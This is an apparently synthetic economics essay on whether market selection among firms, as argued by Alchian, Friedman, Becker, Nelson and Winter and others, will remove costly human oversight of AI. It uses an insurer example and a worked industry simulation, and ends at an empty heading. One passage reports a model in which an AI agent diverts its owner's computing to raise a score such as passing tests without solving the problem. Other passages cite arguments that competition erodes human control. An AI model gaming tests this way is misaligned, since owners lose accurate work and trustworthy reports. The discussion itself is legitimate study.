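# Market selection of firms and the survival of costly human control

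## What market selection is and what it would have to do to remove human control

Market selection is the process by which firms with higher profits gain market share and firms with losses shrink or close. Economists have debated since about 1950 how much of surviving firms' behavior it explains. The debate now bears on artificial intelligence (AI). Many people expect market selection to remove human control from firms that use AI, because keeping people in charge costs money and firms with higher costs lose market share. Whether they are right depends on how large a few quantities are, which is easiest to see in an example.

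Two insurers sell the same household policy. At the first, an employee reads every claim alongside the software's recommendation, and the insurer pays only after the employee approves. At the second, the software decides and pays. In total, a policy costs the first insurer 100 a year and the second 95. If policies sell for 103, the first insurer makes 3 on each and the second makes 8, and both survive. If the price falls to 97, perhaps because more insurers without reviewers have entered the market, the second still makes 2 while the first loses 3. With a million policies and reserves of 12 million, the first insurer can cover its losses for four years, or longer if a parent company or shareholders put in more money.

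So the extra cost makes the difference between profit and loss only at prices between 95 and 100. Above 100 the first insurer covers its costs too. Below 95 both lose money, and whichever has larger reserves may outlast the other. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes two ways that losses push a firm out. A firm that funds itself from retained earnings eventually uses them up. If a firm relies on outside finance, investors will not supply more capital and may withdraw what they have supplied. Investors may do the same to the first insurer even at a price of 103, because its margin of 3 is poor compared with its rival's 8. The second insurer can also spend part of its 8 on lower premiums or advertising, and the first then loses customers without ever having made a loss.

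The trade press describes insurers of both kinds. *Insurers Move AI Upstream Into the Care Decision* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that health insurers are extending their use of AI from processing claims after treatment to deciding which treatments to approve beforehand. *Why claims leaders want AI to automate tasks, not decisions* (Davis, 2026) describes the opposite preference.

### Human control is not the same as human labour

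Human control here means that people in a firm have both the authority and the practical ability to approve, change or stop its decisions. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models a firm whose owner hands computing capacity to an AI agent. The owner keeps formal authority over production but cannot reverse an allocation that the agent has already carried out. An insurer's board would be in much the same position if it had formal power to overrule any payment but learned of payments a month after they were made.

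*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets out four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer must have some action available that would avert the harm (causal power), must know that the harm is coming and which action would prevent it (epistemic access), must be able to carry the action out (self-control), and must want to (fitting intentions). The first three conditions together are a fair account of practical ability. The fourth goes further than the definition of control used here, because a reviewer who could stop a bad payment but does not care to still has control and is using it badly.

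Human control is different from human labour, and a firm can lose either one while keeping the other. Suppose the first insurer keeps all its reviewers but raises their quota until each has twenty seconds per claim. The payroll has not changed, but the reviewers have almost no control left. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes having a person approve each decision as the strongest and slowest form of oversight, but one that "degrades into rubber-stamping under throughput". The same book holds that oversight is real only if people can override the machine without harming their careers, which may not be true for a reviewer with a quota to meet. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn of an "illusion of human control" where people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do it.

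Conversely, the insurer could dismiss nearly all its reviewers and keep six people who check samples of claims, watch the error rates, and can halt the system or reopen past decisions. Gaube and colleagues call this kind of work systemic oversight and count it as a proper layer of oversight alongside correcting single outputs. It is coarser than checking every claim, and a wrongly refused customer may wait a long time before anyone notices. But people still control the firm's decisions, with a small fraction of the labour. Figures on jobs lost to AI are therefore, by themselves, weak evidence about human control.

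### Control cost, and the dispute over its sign

Control cost is the extra cost per unit of output of keeping human control. In the example it is 5 per policy, net of the losses that reviewers prevent. The 5 could be made up of 9 for the reviewers' pay and the delays they cause, minus 4 for the fraudulent or mistaken payments they catch that the software would have let through. If they caught 11 instead, control cost would be minus 2 and the first insurer's total cost would be 93. The insurer without reviewers would then fail at a price of 94.

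The cost of human control also depends on its form. Reviewing every claim costs more as claims increase, but a six-person audit team costs about the same for ten million policies as for one million. If the team costs 600,000 a year, an insurer with one million policies pays 0.6 per policy and an insurer with ten million pays 0.06. An industry of large firms could therefore keep this kind of control very cheaply.

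People who write about AI and firms disagree over whether control cost is positive. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect companies with strict human oversight to end up at a competitive disadvantage. If that happens, control cost must be positive. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) gives a reason to think it will become positive even where it is not yet. The paper argues that corporate boards and other human overseers remain essential as long as people are at least competitive at the relevant tasks, including monitoring, but that the need for oversight erodes as machines overtake them.

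*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), however, draws on work by Athey and colleagues to argue that an organization may do best to leave a decision with a person even where the AI predicts better. People who hold the decision also gather information, which can be worth more to the firm than the gain in accuracy. A claims reviewer who knows that the software will decide anyway has little reason to telephone the garage. Doing without control also has costs that an owner may not see at first. In Pinter's model, part of the agent's objective is a score that is worth nothing to the owner, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it, and the agent uses some of the owner's computing capacity to raise that score. The second insurer's 95 has to include any such waste.

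These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the cost of human control can be negative for one task and positive for another, or change sign as the software improves.

### What selection needs in order to work

Even a large positive control cost is not enough to cause selection on its own. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies three conditions from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin to AI agents: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and different variants spread at different rates. Applied to firms, these conditions require that firms differ in whether they keep people in charge, that the difference persists and is passed on (to new branches or imitators, for example), and that it affects how fast firms grow or whether they survive.

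Each of these conditions can fail. If a law requires every insurer to have a person decide every claim, and every insurer obeys, there is no difference for selection to act on. If each new chief executive reverses the last one's policy on reviewers, the difference does not last long enough for its effects to build up. Selection does not require exact copying, though; as Hendrycks notes, some resemblance between one version and the next is enough.

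The effect on growth or survival can fail less visibly when a firm's other strengths outweigh the cost of control. Suppose the first insurer keeps its reviewers but is unusually good at judging which houses will flood, which saves it 8 per policy and brings its total cost to 92. It outgrows its rival, and human control spreads with it even though control still costs 5. Selection acts on whole firms, so a practice spreads or declines with everything else the firm does. Across hundreds of firms, such coincidences would roughly cancel out if control were unrelated to a firm's other strengths. If well-run firms also tended to keep people in charge, however, they would not cancel out, and control could spread despite its cost.

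### Three ways a practice can disappear

Human control can vanish from an industry because the firms that have it close, because they lose market share, or because they drop it. A little bookkeeping keeps these apart. Let s be a firm's share of the market and h the fraction of its decisions that people control. The fraction of the whole industry's decisions under human control, H, is the sum of s × h over all firms. Between one date and a later one it changes by

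ΔH = Σ h·Δs + Σ s′·Δh

where s′ is the firm's share at the later date. The first sum records market share moving between firms whose practices stay as they were, with closure as the extreme case in which a share drops to zero. The second records firms changing what they do. Hendrycks appeals to a general formula of this kind, the Price equation, to argue that evolutionary reasoning does not depend on biology.

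In a hypothetical market, five insurers have 20 per cent each, and three of them have people approve every claim, so H is 60 per cent. Over some years, one of the three closes, another shrinks to 15 per cent of the market, and the third keeps its share but hands half its claims to software. Insurers without reviewers pick up the lost business. H is now 25 per cent, with 15 points from the insurer that shrank and 10 from the one that automated half its claims. Of the 35-point fall, closure accounts for 20 points, lost share for 5 and the change of practice for 10. New firms that never had reviewers would count as lost share, since they take business from firms that have them. Takeovers need separate treatment, because a firm's name may disappear while its reviewers stay, or the reverse.

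Only closure and lost market share are market selection in the strict sense. Managers may also decide to drop the practice while the firm is profitable, because they expect the price to fall, have seen a rival do it, or prefer more profit to less. Hendrycks's scenario begins with human overseers checking the AI's outputs carefully. After months or years in which nothing needed correcting, firms remove the oversight "in the name of efficiency". No firm has to fail for that to happen, so figures on how quickly weak firms close would not capture it and could make human control look safer than it is. A change of practice is also easier to undo than a closure, at least while the firm still employs people who know how to judge a claim.

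### Profit, productivity and total factor productivity

Much of the research on how firms grow and close measures productivity, but market selection depends on profit. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010) defines productivity as the output a firm gets from a given set of inputs. The most common measure, output per worker, can mislead here because an insurer that replaces reviewers with software will settle more claims per employee even if the software costs as much as the reviewers did.

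Economists often use total factor productivity (TFP), the output obtained from a given combination of labour, capital and materials. In the equation Y = A × F(K, L, M), Y is output, K, L and M are capital, labour and materials, F describes how much those inputs would ordinarily yield, and A is TFP. A firm with a higher A produces more from the same inputs. Researchers can't observe A directly, so they calculate it as the part of output that the measured inputs don't explain, which is why Syverson calls it a measure of ignorance.

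A productive firm need not be profitable, because profit also depends on the prices it charges and pays. The second insurer, with a cost of 95 a policy, loses money if premiums fall to 93. It may also have heavy debts or rent offices in an expensive city. The first insurer might have loyal customers who pay 106, and so make 6 a policy, while the second sells at 97 and makes 2. The less efficient firm then has more money to grow.

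Measurement further blurs the distinction because most data sets record a firm's revenue and not the physical quantity it produced. As Syverson points out, a firm that can charge high prices may therefore look efficient when it is not. The insurer charging 106 would score higher on such a measure. The hours of human reviewers count as an input, but the fairer decisions they produce count as output only if customers pay more for them. So a finding that firms with low TFP tend to shrink applies to human control only to the extent that control lowers TFP, and only if lower TFP means lower profit.

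### Four views and what divides them

The oldest of the four views, which economists associate with Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman, is that competition leaves only firms that behave as if they maximized profit, whatever their managers intend. In Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter's view, a firm is a collection of routines, or ways of doing things that it repeats and passes on, and markets gradually sort these routines while firms search for better ones. Hendrycks expects competition to favour firms that hand decisions to AI, until those that refuse can no longer compete, and so do Kulveit and colleagues. Others expect firms that keep people in charge to do better. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor foresee that control will stay mainly with people and organizations and take up a growing part of people's work.

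The views differ on whether the insurer without reviewers has the lower cost, and on whether the lower-cost firm wins. They also differ on how fast selection works, since a firm that loses 3 a policy can fail within a year or survive for decades, depending on who is prepared to cover the loss. Some firms may have shelter, meaning anything that lets them survive with higher costs than their rivals, and the views differ on how many do and for how long.

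The remaining question is whether AI speeds the process up. Hendrycks stresses that many generations of AI systems could pass in minutes. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect the pace of AI's effects on society to depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on progress in what AI can do. An insurer can replace its software overnight, but that doesn't determine how soon it would let the new software pay claims unsupervised or how soon its rivals would feel the difference.

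## The argument that competition leaves only firms that act like profit maximizers

The argument grew out of a dispute over whether managers make the calculations that economics textbooks attribute to them. In the textbook theory, marginal analysis, a firm maximizes profit by expanding output until one more unit would add as much to its costs as to its revenue. In 1939 Robert Hall and Charles Hitch argued that businessmen instead set prices by a rule of thumb based on the full cost of production. *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (Levallois 2008) traces the quarrel that followed. Richard Lester argued in 1946 that the theory must be wrong because businessmen do not think in its terms, and Fritz Machlup replied that they do think that way. Armen Alchian later said that both positions were irrelevant.

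Alchian had already seen how badly firms predict their own costs. As a consultant to the RAND Corporation, which did research for the US Air Force, he tested the formulas aircraft makers used to forecast the labour each plane would take. For a run of 1,000 planes, the forecasts were wrong by 25 per cent on average. A manufacturer with errors that large cannot tell which of two similar plans is cheaper, however carefully it calculates.

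### Alchian's case for looking at results

Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) starts from a point he credits to the economist Gerhard Tintner, that when the future is uncertain, each action has a range of possible outcomes, and the ranges for different actions overlap. Suppose an insurer expects to earn between 2 and 4 per policy next year if its employees review claims. If software decides alone, the insurer expects anything from a loss of 10 to a profit of 20, with a higher average. Neither choice "maximizes profit", because either could turn out to earn more. Which range the owners prefer depends on how much risk they will accept. After the year ends, someone may be able to work out which choice would have earned more, but by then the decision has been made.

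Alchian therefore set aside what managers intend and looked at what happens to their firms. Firms that make a profit survive and those that make losses disappear, whether the result came from reasoning or luck. To make a profit, a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, so it can survive even when no firm in the market does as well as it could.

A firm's success depends on how its costs compare with those of existing competitors, because those costs limit how low the price can stay. If no existing insurer can provide a policy for less than 100, the price cannot stay below 100 for long, and an insurer with a cost of 100 is fairly safe, even if a better-run firm that nobody has founded could provide the policy for 80.

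Alchian illustrated selection without foresight by imagining thousands of travellers who leave Chicago, each on a road picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which one can predict that all the traffic will soon be on that road, although no traveller planned it. If the petrol moves to another road, some of the stranded travellers can set off again, so the pattern of traffic changes even though no traveller changes roads. The prediction depends on some travellers having picked the right road. If none did, the economist could predict only that everyone will stop.

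In a second example, closer to business, wages rise and every employer tells an interviewer that the firm has not adjusted its workforce. Firms that already used fewer workers and more machinery now have lower costs than the others, so they are more likely to survive. The industry ends up with fewer workers per machine, a change that questionnaires would not detect at all. The Fraser Institute's *Do Firms Need to Maximize for the Model to Fit?* (2023) retells the example with all firms starting at the same cost, so that the wage rise alone causes the differences in cost.

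Cheaper AI could have the same effect as more expensive labour. Insurers that happened to employ few reviewers would gain an advantage without anyone deciding to remove people from decisions, so a survey of insurers' intentions would not reveal the change. But because Alchian's example concerns labour, it applies to human control that takes many hours of work, such as reading every claim, and hardly applies to an insurer that keeps control through a six-person audit team.

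### Luck, imitation and the limits of trial and error

Selection acts on realized profit, so it can favor firms that made a bad bet. Alchian noted that the more uncertain the world, the more likely profits are to go to "venturesome and lucky" people rather than careful ones. Suppose reviewers cost an insurer 5 per policy each year but prevent a disaster that would otherwise strike one year in twenty and cost 200 per policy. On average they prevent losses of 10 per policy each year, so control cost is minus 5. Yet an insurer without reviewers has a 60 per cent chance of going ten years without a disaster, with costs 5 per policy lower every year. Most insurers without reviewers would therefore be ahead after a decade, and by then they might have driven the careful ones out.

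A firm can also survive for a long time by luck. Alchian borrowed an illustration from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops as soon as both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if the players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen would still be playing after a thousand years. So a firm's age is evidence of good management only if one knows how many firms started and what risks they took.

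Manne and Zywicki (2014) draw a bolder lesson from Alchian in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*. They argue that the apparent defects of profitable firms, such as conservatism and excessive bureaucracy, may restrain people's biases, and that the persistence of these features is strong evidence that they help. By the same reasoning, human review that has lasted for decades probably pays for itself. Borel's coin-tossing example suggests that this would be well supported if hundreds of insurers had tried both arrangements and most of the survivors had reviewers, but not if the only evidence were a few old insurers with reviewers.

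Alchian expected real managers to copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, rather than act at random. This could explain the conventional mark-ups and accounting ratios that firms use. A bad copy sometimes works better than the original. In his comparison with biology, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation and positive profit to natural selection.

Alchian had less faith in trial and error. A nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks can climb to the top of one rock, but to reach the top of the mound it may first have to go down. Similarly, an insurer that automates a tenth of its claims might give up because running two systems raises its costs, even if automating everything would have lowered them. When the market is also changing, managers cannot tell whether a better year came from what they did. Alchian concluded that an economist "may be pushing his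 luck too far" in arguing that firms converge on the actions they would have chosen with perfect foresight. Levallois nonetheless reads him as expecting industries to consist, given enough time, solely of maximizing firms, which fits Milton Friedman's position better than Alchian's.

### Friedman's stronger version

In a 1953 essay on method, Friedman argued that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, not by how realistic its assumptions look. One of his examples is the hypothesis that a tree's leaves are arranged as if each one sought as much sunlight as possible, knew the physics of light and could move at once to any free position. Leaves can do none of this, but the hypothesis correctly predicts that they are generally denser on the south side, and less so where something shades that side. This happens because leaves grow better where there is more sun.

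Friedman also considered an expert billiard player, whose shots an observer could predict by assuming that the player solves the equations of motion before each one. The player may say that he just figures it out, but the predictions work because someone who could not get much the same results would not be an expert. Friedman argued that firms likewise behave, under a wide range of circumstances, as if they knew their costs and the demand for their products and maximized their expected returns. He thought that asking businessmen how they decide was about as useful a test of this claim as asking people in their eighties why they have lived so long would be of a theory of longevity.

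Friedman's confidence in the hypothesis of profit maximization rested partly on selection. He argued that a firm that decides by habit or chance prospers and can expand if its decisions happen to match those of a well-informed maximizer. Otherwise it loses resources and lasts only if someone adds more from outside. Blume and Easley quote his conclusion that this process "helps to validate the hypothesis". He gave more weight to the evidence that economists had applied the hypothesis to many specific problems and repeatedly failed to contradict it.

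*Special Issue Introduction*, an essay on evolutionary ideas about strategy and organization, describes Alchian's version as much milder because it leads only to relatively superior firms. The difference matters because a firm can be better than its rivals without being as good as possible, unless one of those rivals is.

The billiard player analogy does little to close this gap. An expert player has taken thousands of shots and seen each result within seconds, whereas an insurer may decide only once whether to let software pay claims unsupervised, and may not learn for years whether that was wise. Practice could make firms good at setting prices but leave them bad at decisions like this.

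Friedman did not claim that the hypothesis always works, and he counted a statement of where a formula works as part of the theory. His essay also discusses the formula for bodies falling in a vacuum, which is accurate for a compact ball dropped from a roof but very inaccurate for a feather. The as-if argument does not settle whether a small control cost affects a firm's survival as little as air affects the ball's fall, or as much as it affects the feather's.

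### Enke on strong competition

Stephen Enke, the colleague who had urged Alchian to publish his classroom remarks, argued from the mild version to the strong one. In a 1951 passage that Blume and Easley quote, he limited the claim to the long run and to firms in active competition rather than isolated monopolies. He argued that under those conditions the only survivors are firms that through luck or skill have optimized their position "almost or completely", so economists can predict the industry's behaviour as if every firm knew how to maximize its long-run profit.

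Suppose every insurer has reviewers and a cost of 100 per policy, including the ordinary return that keeps investors in the business. The price is 103. One insurer drops its reviewers, cuts its cost to 95 and expands. It lowers its price to sell the extra policies, and the others have to follow. Once the price reaches 99, every insurer that still has a cost of 100 is losing money. Then another firm gets its cost down to 92, which puts the first insurer at risk too. Each round lowers the cost a firm needs to survive, until nobody can undercut the remaining firms and they earn only the ordinary return. By then, a firm has to be nearly as efficient as possible to do better than its rivals.

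Each step requires someone to try a cheaper method and then compete on price. Alchian had already considered simply assuming perfect competition and called that assumption very implausible. Later theorems support the conclusion that only firms that act like profit maximizers survive for some kinds of economy and contradict it for others.

### Becker and the discipline of a budget

Gary Becker asked how much of economics would still hold if people behaved irrationally. His *Conducta irracional y teoría económica*, the Spanish translation of a 1962 article, begins with households that choose at random among all the combinations of goods that use up their income. Their average choice is in the middle of what they can afford. If one good becomes more expensive, that middle shifts towards less of it, so households buy less of it on average even though they have no preferences. Households that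 buy what they bought before, out of inertia, also respond, because those that used to buy a lot of the good can no longer afford to. *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018) gives the example of a shopper with a fixed grocery budget who fills the basket at random. When onions go up in price, the shopper brings home fewer of them on average.

Becker applied the same reasoning to what firms buy. Suppose insurers each spend 10 per policy on handling claims and divide the money at random between human review and software. If the price of an hour of review doubles, the industry still spends an average of 5 per policy on review but buys half as many hours, even though no insurer has weighed the merits of human review.

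Firms also face a budget limit, because they cannot make losses forever. Becker described a firm that does not maximize as "spending" some of the profit it could have earned. It can spend up to all of that profit and still survive. An insurer that could earn 8 per policy without reviewers can spend 5 on reviewers and keep 3. If the price falls by 6, it could earn only 2 without reviewers, so it can no longer afford them. Becker also counted income from other sources, so a parent company that contributed 3 per policy would let the insurer keep its reviewers.

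Becker concluded that Alchian's survival argument does not prove that surviving firms act as if they maximized, and that counterexamples are easy to construct. He valued the argument for showing that a budget constrains even irrational firms. This claim is weaker than Friedman's and easier to defend. The budget limits what a firm can spend on human control, and that limit rises and falls with the firm's potential profit.

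Israel Kirzner objected that Becker had not really done without rationality. Kirzner pointed out that Becker's consumers take prices as given, as Langlois (2009) recounts in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*. The argument about firms has a similar gap. The insurer with reviewers comes under pressure only if some rival sees that it would gain by charging less. If the rival is content to sell at 103 and keep its 8, nothing forces the price down.

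### How losses, or merely lower profits, remove a firm

A firm can run out of money either by using up its retained earnings or by losing its investors. The two happen at different speeds and have different triggers.

Retained earnings can gradually shift market share even when no firm makes a loss. Suppose each insurer needs 50 of capital per policy and reinvests all its profit. If the price stays at 103, the insurer without reviewers earns 8 per policy and grows by 16 per cent a year, while the one with reviewers earns 3 and grows by 6 per cent. If they start at the same size, the insurer without reviewers would have 71 per cent of their combined business after ten years. Their growth would probably push the price down before then, and the insurer with reviewers would start to lose money.

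Investors can act much faster, because they respond to what they expect. Blume and Easley describe an extreme case in which investors can trade claims on every possible future event and hold correct expectations. These investors would never fund a firm that does not maximize profit, so such a firm would produce nothing. If some investors are mistaken, they may fund the firm, and its survival then depends on theirs. Mistakes can also work against human control. Investors who wrongly believe that reviewers waste money could withdraw their capital from an insurer whose reviewers more than pay for themselves.

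### Penrose's objection and Alchian's reply

Edith Penrose, the economist later known for her theory of how firms grow, attacked the comparison with biology in 1952. *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?* (Levallois) sets out her case. She held that an analogy explains something only if the two processes have enough in common, and that firms and organisms do not, because people in firms act on motives. In her view, a theory of the firm that ignores the pursuit of profit omits a main cause of what firms do. She also thought the analogy politically harmful, writing that it diverts attention from human decisions, ethics and public policy, and gives the growth of firms an "aura" of naturalness and even inevitability. In a footnote she cited John D. Rockefeller's description of the growth of a large business as merely "a survival of the fittest".

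Alchian answered in 1953 that his theory did not depend on the analogy with biology. An early draft had contained no biology, and he added it because readers thought it would help. He was right on this narrow point, since one can explain why loss-making firms close without mentioning organisms.

But the reply does not address the rest of Penrose's objection. Alchian's travellers choose their roads at random, whereas in an industry people decide which practices to try, and governments decide which ones firms may try. Even on Alchian's account, how common a practice becomes depends partly on how likely anyone is to try it. Alchian also left unclear what makes a firm keep behaving as it did before, which Penrose and later Sidney Winter criticized as a serious weakness. Penrose became more sympathetic to evolutionary economics late in life.

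### What the two versions imply for human control

Suppose five insurers all have people approve every claim, and their costs range from 98 to 104 per policy. Competition may well drive the insurer at 104 out of business. On Alchian's version of the argument, this doesn't reduce human control, because the surviving insurers also use human reviewers. People would keep approving claims even if software could do the work for 80, as long as no insurer tried it.

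That protection is weaker in an industry with many firms. If each of 100 insurers independently had a 2 per cent chance of trying unsupervised software in a given year, the chance that none did would be about 13 per cent. One trial can be enough if it succeeds and the insurer grows quickly or others copy it. The trial will not succeed if control cost is negative.

Taken strictly, Friedman's version of the argument implies that no firm can keep paying for costly control, however small the cost. A firm that pays more than it needs to is not maximizing its returns, and firms that don't maximize do not last, even if the extra cost is only an audit team at 0.06 per policy. Friedman's remarks about the ball and the feather allow a looser reading, in which small departures from maximization make no noticeable difference. On that reading, the as-if argument cannot rule out control that costs a little,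 and someone has to find out how much cost a firm can bear.

The argument is hard to test under either reading. If only firms that maximize profit survive, then an insurer that still has its human reviewers after thirty years must be saving money by keeping them, and the survival of human control could never count against the theory. To avoid this circularity, researchers have to measure the cost of human control directly and then see whether the firms that bear it shrink.

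## Nelson and Winter's account of firms that run on routines

Selection can act only on practices that firms keep up for years, and Alchian did not make clear why a firm would keep up the practices that had made it profitable. Sidney Winter addressed this question in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (Winter, 1964). As Tokumaru recounts in *Innovation and Organization*, Winter distinguished a firm's rule from the action it produces in given circumstances. Suppose one insurer's rule is that a person approves every claim, and another's is that a person approves any claim on which the software's confidence is below 99 per cent. If the software never reaches 99 per cent, people approve every claim at both insurers, and the two have the same costs and grow at the same rate. No one could tell from their profits that the second will drop most of its reviewers once the software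 improves.

Winter used the distinction to criticize Friedman's version of the argument. In his model, profitable firms reinvest and grow and loss-making firms shrink, until every remaining firm breaks even. Some survivors maximize profit as a policy, while others follow a cruder rule that happens to produce the same action at the current price. Firms with the cruder rule would fall behind only if conditions changed and stayed changed long enough to shrink them. A poor rule can also stay common if new firms that use it enter faster than old ones fail. Successful firms also change the conditions in which they succeeded. For example, as insurers without reviewers expand, they might bid up the price of the computing they depend on until they lose their advantage.

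In *Satisficing, Selection, and the Innovating Remnant* (1971), Winter asked when selection would still lead to the textbook competitive outcome if firms merely satisfice, which means keeping a rule as long as its results are good enough. The "innovating remnant" is the minority of firms that try new rules even when they don't need to. Without it, an industry of satisficing insurers could keep its reviewers at a price of 103 indefinitely.

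### Skill, memory and truce

Nelson and Winter's *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) replaced rules with the broader idea of a routine. Their account starts with individuals. The chapter *Skills* (Nelson and Winter, 1982) defines a skill as the ability to carry out a smooth sequence of coordinated behaviour. Much of the knowledge behind a skill is tacit, meaning the person who has it cannot fully explain it. Most swimmers, for example, don't know that they stay afloat by never quite emptying their lungs. A claims reviewer may likewise see that a claim is wrong before being able to say why.

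Nelson and Winter drew a different conclusion from skill than Friedman, who used the billiard player's skill to defend the assumption that firms maximize. People count as skilled because they do better than others, but they may still be far from the best possible performance. Skills also depend on the conditions in which people learned them. A good American driver in England may mistakenly steer right to avoid an oncoming car. Managers who learned to run an insurer when software was unreliable could misjudge new software just as badly, and so could managers who have only known software that worked.

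A firm stores most of its working knowledge by using it. Its manuals and files help, but they can't hold tacit knowledge, and one employee's knowledge is often useless without another's. For example, a hand signal for lowering a hook slightly works only if the crane operator recognizes it. People get worse at skills they use only once a year, and drills are an expensive and inferior substitute for the real task.

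This matters for the cheap kind of human control, the six-person audit team that can halt the software. If the team has not halted it for three years, it still has the authority but may no longer be able to use it, because nobody remembers how to settle claims by hand for a week. For the same reason, an insurer that dismissed its reviewers could not restore the old routine just by rehiring the same number of people. The new reviewers would have to rebuild it from whatever clues their predecessors left. Nelson and Winter call the resulting changes in a routine mutations. They expect most undirected mutations to be harmful, because the parts of a complex organization depend on one another and nobody understands the whole.

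A routine is also a truce between people whose interests differ. Supervisors get the usual amount of work, employees accept the usual amount of checking, and both sides avoid demands that might restart the conflict. Nelson and Winter give an example of checking that is close to human sign-off. Without elaborate financial controls, they argue, more bank employees would take money from the till or approve doubtful loans to businesses in which they had an interest. Applying these controls is part of many bank employees' daily work, and the controls partly define every job in the bank.

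An insurer's sign-off may work in the same way. Besides catching the software's mistakes, it may stop an employee from steering payments to a friend, and it may settle an old quarrel over whether the sales or the claims department decides about a valued customer. A manager who proposes abolishing it to save on wages then also reopens the quarrel. Nelson and Winter thought that fear of breaking the truce was, in general, a powerful force holding organizations to inflexible routines. That fear may keep insiders from suggesting a saving that looks easy to an outsider.

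The truce can also make control nominal. What people routinely do often differs from the official standard, and everyone allows for the difference. Reviewers who are supposed to read each claim may read one in ten and sign the rest unread, with everyone's tacit agreement, and this arrangement can be stable.

### How routines change

The formula for H, the fraction of an industry's decisions under human control, separates shifts in market share between firms from changes in what firms do. *Schumpeterian Competition in Alternative Technological Regimes* (Winter, 1983) calls the first selection and the second search.

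Firms also follow routines when they search for new ones. In Tokumaru's summary, Nelson and Winter distinguished routines for daily operation, routines that govern investment, and routines for modifying other routines. At an insurer, these might be the sign-off on claims, the rule for opening branches and the yearly review of procedures. New ideas can come from rivals, inside the firm or elsewhere. Winter notes that in some industries equipment suppliers do most of the research, so a firm receives an almost complete new routine and only has to adapt it. An insurer that buys a finished claims system is in that position.

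Firms start searching when their results are poor. In Winter's 1983 model, a firm whose recent returns are below the industry average has an even chance each quarter of changing its policy on innovation and imitation spending. If it does, it moves about a sixth of the way towards the industry's average policy, plus or minus a random error. The same rule could also apply to human review. Suppose one insurer has people approve every claim, while the industry average is 40 per cent. If a bad year led the insurer to change its policy, it would cut its own figure to around 90 per cent, whether or not the reviewers had contributed to the poor returns.

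### The industry model

Winter's model describes one industry whose firms all make the same product. Let K be a firm's capital and A its productivity, here meaning output per unit of capital. Firm i produces

Qᵢ = Aᵢ × Kᵢ

and the price P depends on the total output of all firms, falling as output rises. Each firm's profit per unit of capital is

πᵢ = P × Aᵢ − c − mᵢ − nᵢ

where c is the cost of production per unit of capital, including an ordinary return to investors, and m and n are what the firm spends per unit of capital on imitation and on innovation.

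That spending gives the firm a chance in each period to find something to imitate, with probability a × mᵢ × Kᵢ, and something new, with probability b × nᵢ × Kᵢ. The constants a and b reflect how easy imitation and innovation are. A firm with more capital therefore has a higher chance of each at the same rate of spending. An imitator draws at random from the productivity levels now in use, with each firm's level weighted by its capital. An innovator draws from a range of possibilities that improves over time as outside knowledge advances. The firm then adopts the highest of its old productivity, the level it found to copy and the level it invented.

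A firm's capital wears out at a fixed rate, and the firm invests as much as it wants to in replacing or adding to it, up to the limit of what it can finance. It wants to invest more when the price is high relative to its unit cost, and less when its market share is already large. How much it can finance depends on its profit. A firm closes if its capital falls below a minimum or if it makes heavy losses for long enough.

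The model does not include human control, but one can add it as lower productivity. In Winter's numbers for a quarter of a year, c is 0.16, capital wears out at 3 per cent, and the price is 64 divided by total output. If the insurer with reviewers has a productivity of 0.16 and the insurer without them has 0.1684, their unit costs are 1.00 and 0.95, which are the 100 and 95 of the earlier example divided by a hundred. Both start with 200 units of capital, and neither spends anything on search.

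In the first quarter they produce 32.0 and 33.7, so the price is 64/65.7, or 0.974. The insurer with reviewers loses 0.0041 per unit of capital, and its rival earns the same amount. If neither limits its investment to protect the price, Winter's rule sets desired investment at 1.03 minus the ratio of unit cost to price. This is 0.004 for the insurer with reviewers, which replaces little of the 0.03 that wears out, so its capital falls by 2.6 per cent. Its rival wants to invest 0.055 but can finance only 0.042, from the 0.03 set aside for wear, its profit of 0.004 and loans of twice that profit, so its capital grows by 1.2 per cent. Repeating the calculation twice gives the rest of the table.

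| Quarter | Capital, with reviewers | Capital, without | Price | Profit per unit of capital, with reviewers | Profit per unit of capital, without | Market share, with reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200.0 | 200.0 | 0.974 | −0.0041 | 0.0041 | 48.7% |
| 2 | 194.7 | 202.5 | 0.981 | −0.0031 | 0.0052 | 47.7% |
| 3 | 190.9 | 205.6 | 0.982 | −0.0029 | 0.0054 | 46.9% |

The insurer with reviewers loses about one percentage point of market share a quarter. If nothing else changed, it would lose half its share in about seven years and shrink below Winter's minimum size in about two decades. Its losses would never force it to close, because the model sets the threshold for that at roughly 5 per cent of capital a quarter and this insurer loses less than 1 per cent.

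Two changes to the example alter the result a great deal. The first is to use Winter's full investment rule, under which firms with a large market share limit their investment because expanding would lower the price of everything they sell. With about half the market each, both insurers would invest nothing at a price of 0.974 and let 3 per cent of their capital wear out. Total output would fall to 63.7 and the price would rise to 1.004, so the insurer with reviewers would cover its costs again within one quarter. It could stay in business as long as both insurers kept limiting their investment.

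The other change is to let the insurer with reviewers search for methods to imitate. Suppose it has a 10 per cent chance each quarter of finding one. Its rival holds about half the industry's capital, so about half the time it would find the rival's method. That gives it a 5 per cent chance each quarter, or roughly a three in four chance over seven years. In this example, the insurer would probably drop its reviewers before competition halved its business.

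The model assumes that firms imitate exactly and can recognize a more productive method when they find one. If control cost were negative, human sign-off would spread by the same two routes under the same equations.

### What the simulations showed

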